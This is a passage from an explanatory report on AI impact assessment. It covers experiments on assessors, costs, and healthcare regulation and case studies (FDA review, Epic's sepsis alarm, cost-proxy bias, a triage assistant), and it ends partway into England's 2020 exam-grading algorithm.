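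### Can assessors find the harms?

Three experiments are relevant here, and all used imaginary or proposed products. Johnson and Heidari studied 38 students in an 80-minute online class in March 2023. Each member of a team played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. The team then completed a questionnaire from Canada's government, Microsoft or a US federal council.

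Students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale after they completed the forms, and more of them proposed specific remedies. As with the question about children, their concerns reflected what their form asked about. Five students who had used Microsoft's form, which asks about stereotyping, added stereotyping to their main concerns. But every team completed a form, so some of the change may have come from discussing the product in class rather than from the forms themselves.

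Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, tested people more like those who would do the job. They recruited 24 practitioners who worked on AI products but were not privacy experts. They randomly gave half of them a structured template and the other half a version with suggestions from a language model. Each person had 25 minutes to describe three privacy risks of a proposed product and 15 minutes to plan how to address them. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version each person had used.

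| Experts' average rating, out of 6 | Template | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

A rating of 4 meant "slightly agree". Non-specialists can evidently describe serious risks in under half an hour, at least when given a list of risk types. They were noticeably worse at working out how to address those risks and didn't always realise it, since they rated their own plans as effective for 56 of the 72 risks. Every participant used a tool, so the study can't establish how much the template itself helped. Each participant chose only three risks, and the experts judged those three without checking whether a worse one was missing.

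*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, by Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), reports on ten team workshops held in June and July 2025 with 54 participants. Half of the teams had an AI assistant. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered a system that helps allocate donated kidneys. Five raters, drawn from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering, scored the quality of each item the teams listed.

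| Items listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Govers and colleagues report that AI help produced 48% more items for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system. However, the increase calculated from their counts for the kidney system is 41%, and 22% matches the increase in benefits alone. The increase in risks, which matters most for finding harms, was a modest 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Raters judged the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams more plausible and more severe, but saw no significant difference on either measure for the kidney system.

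Only one team worked under each combination of product, method and AI help, so a single talkative group could have shifted the totals. The assistant also ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old, and a current model might contribute more on a specialised subject such as transplants. People more often thought of societal and long-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested failures of the model itself, and this difference may persist with newer models. A team that starts with the AI's list could easily stay focused on model failures. Participants generally preferred to develop their own ideas first and use the AI when they got stuck.

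Together, the experiments reasonably support the claim that ordinary assessors with a good structure can find serious harms, but they provide little evidence about how many the assessors miss.

### Do findings change decisions?

The evidence here is weaker. Several practitioners in Lee's study doubted that their reports would matter. One said that after a developer raises a privacy risk, "it's ultimately up to leadership" whether to act on it. Another thought that developers' reports would never reach leadership, because developers would not want to get into trouble for missing something.

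Late assessments have even less influence. Five of Wairimu's interviewees described assessment as mostly an afterthought, and one said that changes are harder to make at that stage. A small deployer may also lack the power to get a problem fixed. The legal aid office can't make a large vendor retrain its model, although it can refuse to buy, restrict the use or add a human check. It has fewer of these options once it has signed a long contract.

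Environmental assessment has a much longer record than AI assessment. In *Environmental impact assessment* (2007), a review of the field, Jay, Jones and colleagues concluded that it had a relatively limited influence on development decisions. This gives reason to doubt that AI assessment, which is newer and less demanding, will have more. But a developer who expects an assessment may drop the worst design before submitting anything, and a count of altered or refused projects would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would have to compare early plans with final ones, in places with and without a duty to assess.

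AI systems are in one respect easier to change than dams or motorways, because the legal aid office can switch off a feature or send one group's requests to a person at little cost. Managers can use this as an excuse to launch first and promise to fix things later, which is another reason to set conditions for switching the system off.

### Can outsiders check an assessment?

Finding what an assessment omits takes different knowledge from judging what it includes. In the brainstorming study, raters agreed fairly well about the quality of each item, with agreement scores between 0.69 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because researchers had also read what applicants wrote about waiting, they noticed that Canada's visa assessment overlooked the harm of waiting.

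Outside checking therefore requires a published document, readers who know the people affected, and some way to verify the facts. The office's neighbours can't tell from a website whether the system missed none of 150 urgent requests, so they depend on the reviewer who reran the test. This premise holds only if the law requires publication and review along with the assessment, and most current law doesn't.

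### Does it become a ritual?

The most common objection is that organisations will fill in the form and carry on as before. Wairimu's interviews contain plenty of evidence for this. Half of the 24 people who described how thorough assessments were used or had seen a lightweight approach, and several compared it to box-ticking. One said the finished document is set aside and forgotten.

An empty assessment can be worse than none if it reassures people. In the brainstorming study, participants who had assessed the chatbot with AI help were afterwards less anxious about it and more comfortable recommending it to a friend than those without AI help (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97). They had listed more risks, but also more remedies, and nobody had built any of those remedies.

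Whether an assessment becomes an empty ritual depends partly on its design. An organisation can easily tick yes when asked whether it has an appeals procedure. It is harder to fake a test on 300 real files when the limit is set in advance and a reviewer will rerun some of them. Even a poor assessment creates a dated record of what the organisation knew and who approved the system, which can help someone who is later harmed. These points justify a short compulsory assessment that includes real tests, but not a long questionnaire without them.

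### What would it cost?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost suppliers another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It is a mistake to use these figures for the cost of impact assessments, because the proposal did not contain the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the European Parliament added to its negotiating position in 2023.

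A rough budget for the legal aid office is easy to draw up:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Describe the decision, the alternatives and the groups affected | 20 |
| Have two lawyers check 300 test cases, at ten minutes each | 100 |
| Have six caseworkers try the system for four hours | 24 |
| Interview ten past clients | 20 |
| Independent review | 24 |
| Write and publish the assessment | 32 |
| Total | 220 |

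At $60 an hour, this comes to $13,200, or about 37 cents for each of the 36,000 requests the office will handle in three years. Nearly half of the time is spent on test cases, which a careful buyer would want anyway. In a statement from the EU's rights agency, FRA, its director Sirpa Rautio goes further and calls assessing rights risks "good practice and good for business". Her claim isn't a cost estimate, but it may be true for many organisations.

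Small organisations have more reason to complain. An office with 500 requests a year would pay the same $13,200, or $8.80 a request, and probably doesn't have 150 urgent files to test. Several small offices could share a test set and a reviewer, and each would then check only what differs locally. Organisations can also avoid repeating the same facts across assessments. ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on aligning the assessment with others, such as those for privacy and security. Some interviewees wanted to combine the assessments into one document, though one warned that it might run to 100 pages.

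### Models that can do almost anything

A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess. The same assistant can draft a letter, translate a payslip or advise someone whether to appeal. Half the teams in Johnson and Heidari's class assessed a video agent whose users would decide what it did, and the rest assessed a version that conducted first interviews with job applicants. Students assessing the open-ended version reported that parts of all three questionnaires did not seem to apply, especially if they were using Canada's form, which asks for the intended use.

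The model's provider and the deployer should divide the work of assessment. The provider can test for dangers that arise in almost any use, such as invented facts or help with crime. The deployer assesses the uses it plans to allow. A legal aid office that gives staff a general assistant, for example, might permit drafting and translation after a short assessment of each, but forbid ranking clients until it has completed a full assessment of that use.

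Staff will still find new uses. A caseworker with 60 unread requests may paste them into the assistant and ask which are most urgent, and the office will then be using the assistant for triage, which nobody has assessed. The office can look for such uses by reading a sample of prompts after the first month, with safeguards for clients' confidentiality. If 2% of prompts are attempts at triage, a random sample of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^200). The office can then assess that use or block it.

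This works for an organisation that controls how its staff use a model. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has far less control, and its users may ask about anything from tax to suicide. The company can assess the most common and most dangerous uses first, release the product in stages and study how people use it. Any forecast will miss many uses, so stopping conditions after launch matter more than they do for a system with a single purpose. Before release, the company should decide which kinds of harm would make it withdraw a feature, and who has the authority to do so outside working hours.

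## Healthcare

A hospital rarely has to start an assessment from scratch, because regulators have already reviewed many of the AI products it buys. Those reviews cover the product and the use its maker declares, but not how many nurses are on duty when an alarm sounds at night or how they respond.

### What FDA review covers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. Most of these products take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *K250680* (2026) concerns software from Bayesian Health that helps staff detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff may use it only alongside other evidence, and it has not been validated for children, maternity patients, people within 90 minutes of surgery or unstabilised trauma patients. A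 hospital that buys it must still ensure that staff don't rely on it for those groups, decide who responds to the alarm and find out how well it works for other patients.

Much decision-support software never reaches the FDA. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information about a patient, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
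- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance on these conditions, replaced a stricter 2022 version. The FDA now chooses not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Small differences in a product can therefore decide whether anyone reviews it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing in March, gives examples.

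| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

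The FDA considers urgency relevant because it thinks people under time pressure are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion without considering other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency's only citation for this concern is a 2004 aeronautics article. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues is more recent and supports the general concern about over-reliance, but not the link with urgency.

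In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcome some of the changes but warn that risk scores could endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor which of its functions the FDA has reviewed. If the FDA has reviewed none of them, the hospital's own test may be the first independent one.

### Generative AI devices

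The FDA has no specific rules yet for devices built on generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and comments closed on 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so a vendor cannot claim to comply with it.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes rating the risk of healthcare software by how far it acts by itself and how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output. Testing would then start with benchmarks, followed by "clinical confirmation", which could involve real patient records, actors playing patients or a trial in a working clinic. This second stage would account for the user and the setting, which benchmark scores leave out.

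The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would get useful products to patients sooner, but some testing would then happen on hospitals' patients. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it.

Many of these products run on another company's language model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, whatever tests the model's developer had run. The paper also raises the possibility of using contracts and technical controls to detect changes to the underlying model. Hospitals can already ask for these contracts and controls.

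### The discrimination rule and the lost label

Hospitals that take federal money must also follow section 92.210 of the nondiscrimination rule in the Federal Register (2024). It forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, these include paper triage flowcharts as well as software. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

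A court has since struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions. The Department of Health and Human Services announced in June that the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026). Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* notes that the department had reorganised and taken down several online compliance resources.

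Hospitals will soon lose a source of information that would help them comply. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supply and give users 31 facts about it, including its funding, training data, validation and known limits. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) removed both requirements in its HTI-5 rule, which takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office.

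ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed only 14, but ONC still dropped the model information as planned. It argued that these "model cards" were rarely opened by clinicians and discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety should be handled by the FDA and under the nondiscrimination rule. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

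ONC is probably right about clinicians, who have little time to read about training data during a consultation. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. Those teams need the information once, before they buy. A better reform would have removed the duty to display this information on clinicians' screens and kept the duty to supply it to the hospital.

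Hospitals can put the 31 items in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again with each update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that depends on one supplier for all its records has much less leverage.

### Which European hospital systems need a FRIA

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. Most diagnostic software is high-risk only under Article 6(1), so it does not require an FRIA. Whether a public hospital must carry out an FRIA therefore depends on what each system does.

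| System in a public hospital | Route into the high-risk category | FRIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Annex III, and often device law too | Yes |
| Deciding who is eligible for publicly funded care | Annex III | Yes |
| Screening applicants for nursing jobs | Annex III | Yes |
| Reading chest X-rays | Device law only | No |
| Warning of sepsis on a ward | Device law only | No |
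| Reminding patients of appointments | Normally neither | No |

An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device still needs a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because being listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act is enough to require one. The vendor would struggle to use the exemption in Article 6(3), which doesn't cover systems that profile people, because assessing a named patient's health is a form of profiling.

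Device law largely protects patients from inaccurate products, and lawmakers may have assumed that this was enough. But a product's effects also depend on the hospital that uses it. If software flags possible lung tumours on the X-rays of 70 people a week and the hospital has 40 follow-up scans available, 30 people have to wait, and patients who can't take time off work at short notice may wait longest. The maker could not have tested for this. A hospital that uses AI to order its waiting list for routine surgery could also escape Article 27 if the software does not determine eligibility, although months of delay can do serious harm.

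A hospital could voluntarily carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for any system that affects who gets care or how soon. The hospital will usually need a data protection impact assessment for such a system anyway, because health records are sensitive data.

### A sepsis alarm that came too late

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm built into Epic's health-record software. Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The sample was 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

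Researchers evaluated Epic's sepsis prediction model mainly by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Epic had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

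| At an alert score of 6 or more | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 (sensitivity 33%) |
| With sepsis and no alert | 1,709 |
| With sepsis and an alert, but no timely antibiotics from clinicians | 183 |

Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find each case of sepsis. The last row matters more, because an alarm about a patient already on antibiotics adds little. Only one alert in 38 (183 of 6,971) concerned a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time.

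Asking when the alarm gives staff information they don't already have would have exposed the problem. Epic's definition of sepsis relied on billing codes. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not "clinically meaningful". In a later study at the same university, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from data reflecting doctors' existing suspicion of an infection.

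More recent results are mixed. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients, had performed well at four health systems in tests published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. A hospital should not reject the new version because of the old one's results, but it also shouldn't assume that the four health systems resemble its own. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the older model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

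A model can perform well outside the health system it came from. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 visits to another organisation's emergency departments and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that Sepsis Watch is far better than Epic's alarm, since Kamran's results show how much an AUC depends on which predictions the researchers count.

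### Health costs as a stand-in for need

The other failure involved a model that worked as designed. US health systems used it to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared the model's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

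The algorithm predicted future health costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. As a result, at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

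This system would have passed a bias audit that checked its cost predictions. An assessor could have exposed the problem by asking whether perfect predictions would get help to the right people. They would not have, because even perfect cost predictions would have favoured patients who found it easy to see a doctor. The hospital could have checked for this with the blood tests and diagnoses it already had.

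After contacting the developer, the researchers worked with it on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the bias, measured in excess chronic illnesses among Black patients, by 84%. Under the federal nondiscrimination rule, which came later, the duty to identify risky tools would cover a similar algorithm because this one used age and sex as inputs. But it did not use race, so a hospital that checked only the inputs could still miss the racial bias, which came from using cost as the target.

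### Measuring care in Nairobi

Both of those studies compared a system's output with patients' records. To find out whether a system improves care, researchers have to look at what clinicians do with it. One of the largest studies to do so is *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi.

Penda built an assistant called AI Consult on GPT-4o, an older model. It ran in the background during a visit, checked the clinician's notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at a red warning but could overrule it. Penda switched the assistant on for some clinicians at 15 clinics and left it off for others. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 of those visits for errors.

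Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Early on, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, but they did so less often after Penda coached them and had colleagues promote the tool. A hospital that bought the same assistant without this coaching and promotion might benefit less.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. When Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people with a cough or a rash recover anyway, so detecting an effect would require a much larger study or one focused on sicker patients. The physicians also judged care from written records, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was, although fuller notes have some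 value of their own. OpenAI also helped to run the study, which tested its own model.

Even so, the study is better evidence for a clinic considering such a tool than any score on medical exam questions, because it involved real patients, ordinary working conditions and a comparison group.

### Running a system in silence

Before any trial that affects care, a hospital can run a silent trial, in which the system processes data from current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. The FDA's discussion paper calls this shadow deployment. The hospital later compares the system's output with the clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes.

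A silent trial can find faults that tests on old files miss, because live data may arrive late, incomplete or in a new format. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong and colleagues describe a model that reads ultrasound scans of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance, but no child received worse care as a result. The team found changes in the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

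A silent trial raises an ethical problem if the system correctly flags a dying patient whom staff have missed, because somebody must decide whether to tell them. The hospital should settle this beforehand, for example by having a doctor outside the trial check the most alarming outputs within an hour. Those patients then no longer count as unaffected by the system, but this is a minor drawback. A silent trial also can't show how clinicians will respond to the output, so a test with users must still follow.

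### A gate before development, and a certificate for the hospital

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed an assessment for a much earlier stage, when developers apply for data. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment: A Case Study in Healthcare* (2022) describes the process for companies and researchers who want medical images from England's National Health Service (NHS) to build AI products. Applicants first write down the possible benefits and harms of their project. They then discuss these with patients and members of the public in a workshop, revise the assessment and submit it to a data access committee, which can refuse the data. The assessment is meant to be published.

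The NHS assessment gives an outside body the power to reject an application, which Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not. Developers can also still change the project cheaply at this stage, but nobody knows yet which hospitals will use the product or how. An applicant can say whether the images include enough patients with dark skin, but not whether a particular hospital has enough radiologists. The assessment could prevent a badly conceived product from being built, but hospitals would still need to do their own assessments.

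The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, focuses on the hospital rather than the AI product. In September 2025 it published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, and announced a voluntary certification for 2026. The guidance has seven parts: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training.

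Certification could make a hospital's board take AI oversight seriously, because boards already understand accreditation. But a certificate for good procedures does not show that any particular tool works. A hospital with an excellent committee could still approve a sepsis alarm after reading only the vendor's figures. Certification would be more useful if inspectors picked one system at random and asked to see the hospital's own test results.

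### Assessing a triage assistant

An emergency department with 60,000 visits a year wants to use a language model to help its triage nurses. A nurse writes a short note and enters the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and the model suggests one of five levels of urgency. In the EU, a public hospital would need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for this. In the US, the model would almost certainly count as a medical device, because triage is too urgent to meet the fourth condition for exemption. The hospital should therefore ask for evidence of FDA review.

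To get a baseline, the department first runs the assistant silently for four weeks, or about 4,600 visits, while nurses triage as usual. Senior clinicians who see neither the nurse's level nor the assistant's then judge how urgent each case was. They put 690 patients in the two most urgent levels. Nurses had ranked 55 of them too low (8.0%), and the assistant would have ranked 40 too low (5.8%).

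The assistant looks better on average, but not for patients who had spoken through an interpreter. Of the 70 urgent patients in this group, the assistant ranked 11 too low and the nurses ranked 6 too low. A gap of five patients could be chance, so the reviewers read the 11 notes. Most were very short, because nurses write less while working through a telephone interpreter, and the assistant had treated symptoms missing from the note as symptoms the patient didn't have. The department decides to leave the assistant off for these patients until it has a fix and more cases to review.

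For the other 620 urgent patients, the department compares the two sets of errors:

| | Assistant right | Assistant too low |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse right | 554 | 17 |
| Nurse too low | 37 | 12 |

The assistant could help the 37 patients whom only the nurse got wrong, but it could harm the 17 whom only the assistant got wrong if nurses followed its suggestions. Both effects depend on how often nurses accept the suggestions, so the department gives 20 nurses written cases, some with deliberately wrong suggestions. They accept 60% of the good corrections and 40% of the bad suggestions. At those rates, about 22 patients would gain and 7 would lose, and the number ranked too low would fall from 49 to 34. But if nurses late in a night shift accepted only 20% of the good corrections and half of the bad suggestions, about 7 patients would gain and 8 or 9 would lose.

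The department can avoid most of that danger by letting the assistant raise the urgency level a nurse has assigned but never lower it. The 17 patients are then safe from bad suggestions, and the number ranked too low falls to about 27. But if nurses wrongly move up 3% of the 3,910 less urgent patients, about four more people a day join the urgent queue. Nurses may also start to treat the lack of a suggestion as confirmation, and so become less careful in their own first judgement. The department can use written cases to test for this too.

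Language models can also answer differently when somebody rewords a note, so the department runs 200 notes several times each, with small changes in wording, and counts how often the suggested level changes. It then writes down its stopping conditions:

- The assistant stays silent for any group in which it misses more urgent patients than nurses do.
- Staff switch it off if the typical wait for truly urgent patients rises by more than five minutes.
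- A death or an emergency transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a low ranking triggers a review of that case.
- If a monthly check of 100 random visits finds more errors than the baseline, the assistant goes back to silent running.
- So does any new version of the underlying model.

A check of 100 visits will include only about 15 urgent patients, so it can detect a collapse in quality but not a gradual decline. The department should combine the results every quarter.

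It should also record how often nurses overrule the assistant. Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatments in advance shows how such records allow people to ask whether software is making errors. Nonalgorithmic, drawing on documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests and that 84% had approval after human review. People therefore approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 ÷ 38). This is not an error rate, because the software may have simply passed some of these cases to a person.

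### What small hospitals can manage

In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got them from the supplier of their health-record software. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with better finances and those in a larger system were more likely to have run these tests. The survey predates most current language-model tools, which are harder to test.

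A small hospital may lack cases and staff as well as money. A rural hospital with 8,000 emergency visits a year and the same share of urgent patients would need about seven months to collect the 690 cases that the larger department saw in four weeks, and by then the vendor may have changed the model. The hospital may also have no data analyst, and its few senior clinicians are the people it can least spare to review files.

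Small hospitals can have good reason to use AI. They often have no specialist on duty at night, so a good assistant may help their patients more than it would help patients at a teaching hospital. These hospitals should still be subject to assessment, because their patients are often older and further from other care, and a vendor's test data may include few people like them.

Small hospitals can share most of the work. Ten of them, using the same version of the system and the same protocol, would collect about 690 urgent cases in three weeks. One team could review all the files, and a purchasing group could negotiate a single contract covering the 31 model facts, notice of updates and the right to publish results. Each hospital would still have to check for itself whether its data reach the system correctly, who responds to an alert at night and whether the nearest specialist can take the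 extra referrals. A clinician and a manager could do that in a few days. If a vendor won't allow a shared test, a small hospital has a good reason to choose another product.

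## Education

Unlike many medical devices, which the FDA reviews before sale, most educational software is sold without a regulator's review, so a school's own assessment may be the first independent one. Pupils can't easily leave a school whose software they distrust, and a poor decision about them at 11 or 16 can affect them for years.

### What the law covers

The EU AI Act lists four uses in education and vocational training as high-risk:

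- deciding who gets into an institution or which one they attend
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer what a pupil studies next
- judging what level of education someone should receive
- watching for forbidden behaviour during tests

From December 2027, state schools and universities that use such systems will need a fundamental rights impact assessment. A homework chatbot that doesn't assess pupils is normally not on the list.

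Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban allows exam software to look for a hidden phone but not to infer whether a candidate is nervous. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so software that infers a pupil's mood from typed messages falls outside it.

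In the United States, no general federal law requires a school to assess an AI system's impact before using it. Civil rights law prohibits schools that take federal money from discriminating, whether or not they use software to do so, and privacy law limits what they do with pupils' records. Ohio required its school districts to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but that policy could deal mainly with cheating. California's risk assessment rules apply to businesses and not to public schools.

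England relies on guidance. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets product safety standards, mainly for suppliers, and the department last updated them in January 2026. The department expects a risk assessment for every product, a data protection impact assessment, testing with children and a complaints procedure. Suppliers of products for pupils should also publish a child-development impact plan stating the effects they expect, how they will measure them and when they will review the results. These products should offer hints before answers and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt.

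The plan is a good idea because it makes a supplier predict an effect on children and then check the prediction. But nobody has to approve the plan, and a supplier can choose measures that are easy to meet. The standards count automated marking as an educational use, yet the child-development part applies only to products that pupils use themselves. It would not cover a marking tool that only teachers operate, even if the tool changed how pupils write.

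### How England calculated grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included A-levels, which most English pupils heading for university take at 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and for a ranking of the pupils. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A-level results at A or A* from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, but ministers had told Ofqual to keep results similar to previous years as far as possible.

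Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the model that it used to standardise the grades:

1. Take the grades that the school's pupils achieved in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than those pupils had.
3. Hand out the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
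4. Move the grade boundaries nationally so that overall results fit the national prediction.

In the second step, the share of pupils reaching a given grade is *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*), where *c* is the school's past share, *q* is the share predicted for this year's pupils from their earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for past pupils, and *r* is the proportion of pupils with earlier results. In Ofqual's example, 42.7% of a school's past pupils got a B or better. The predictions are 43.7% for this year's pupils and 38.3% for past pupils, and *r* is 0.89, so the new share is 47.5% (42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4). In a class of 35, the top 17 pupils get at least a B.

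This calculation does not use the teachers' own grades. In the same example, the formula puts 3.1% of the class, about one pupil in 35, below the lowest pass grade, so the lowest-ranked pupil provisionally fails even if the teacher had expected a D. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently got an A* would probably not get one either.

Past results are a poor guide for small groups, so Ofqual used teachers' grades for the smallest classes. For somewhat larger classes, up to about 15 pupils when current and past entries were averaged, the model combined teachers' grades with the statistics.

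| Change from the teacher's grade | Share of 718,276 A-level grades |
|---|---|
| Lowered by one grade | 35.6% |
| Lowered by two or more | 3.5% |
| Unchanged | 58.7% |
| Raised | 2.2% |

The model lowered about 281,000 grades, some 25,000 by two grades or more. Almost half of sixth-form college principals told their association that the calculated grades were much lower than those they had submitted, according to Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020). Pupils protested, and on 17 August, four days after results day, the government and Ofqual dropped the model. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

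### What Ofqual's assessment missed

Before deploying the model, Ofqual ran it on 2019 data to check whether errors in a school's predicted results correlated with its pupils' sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs or deprivation. It found very small effects and concluded that the model would not make existing inequalities worse.

That was a sensible test of bias between groups, though it covered only eight subjects, three of them at A-level. It could not show whether the right individuals got the grades. If the model predicts 17 Bs for a school where 17 pupils would have earned one, the school's total is correct even if five of the Bs go to the wrong pupils. Ofqual tested accuracy for individuals separately, but assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct, which nobody could check. Even with that assumption, its headline measure counted a result as accurate if it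 was within one grade of the correct one, although a one-grade difference can decide a university place.

The tests also left out the type of school, which mattered because of the exception for small classes. Ofqual expected the exception to produce generous results and reasonably accepted this, because the alternative was to mark down everyone in larger classes to compensate. But an assessor should then have checked which students were in the small classes.

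| | Latin | Psychology |
|---|---|---|
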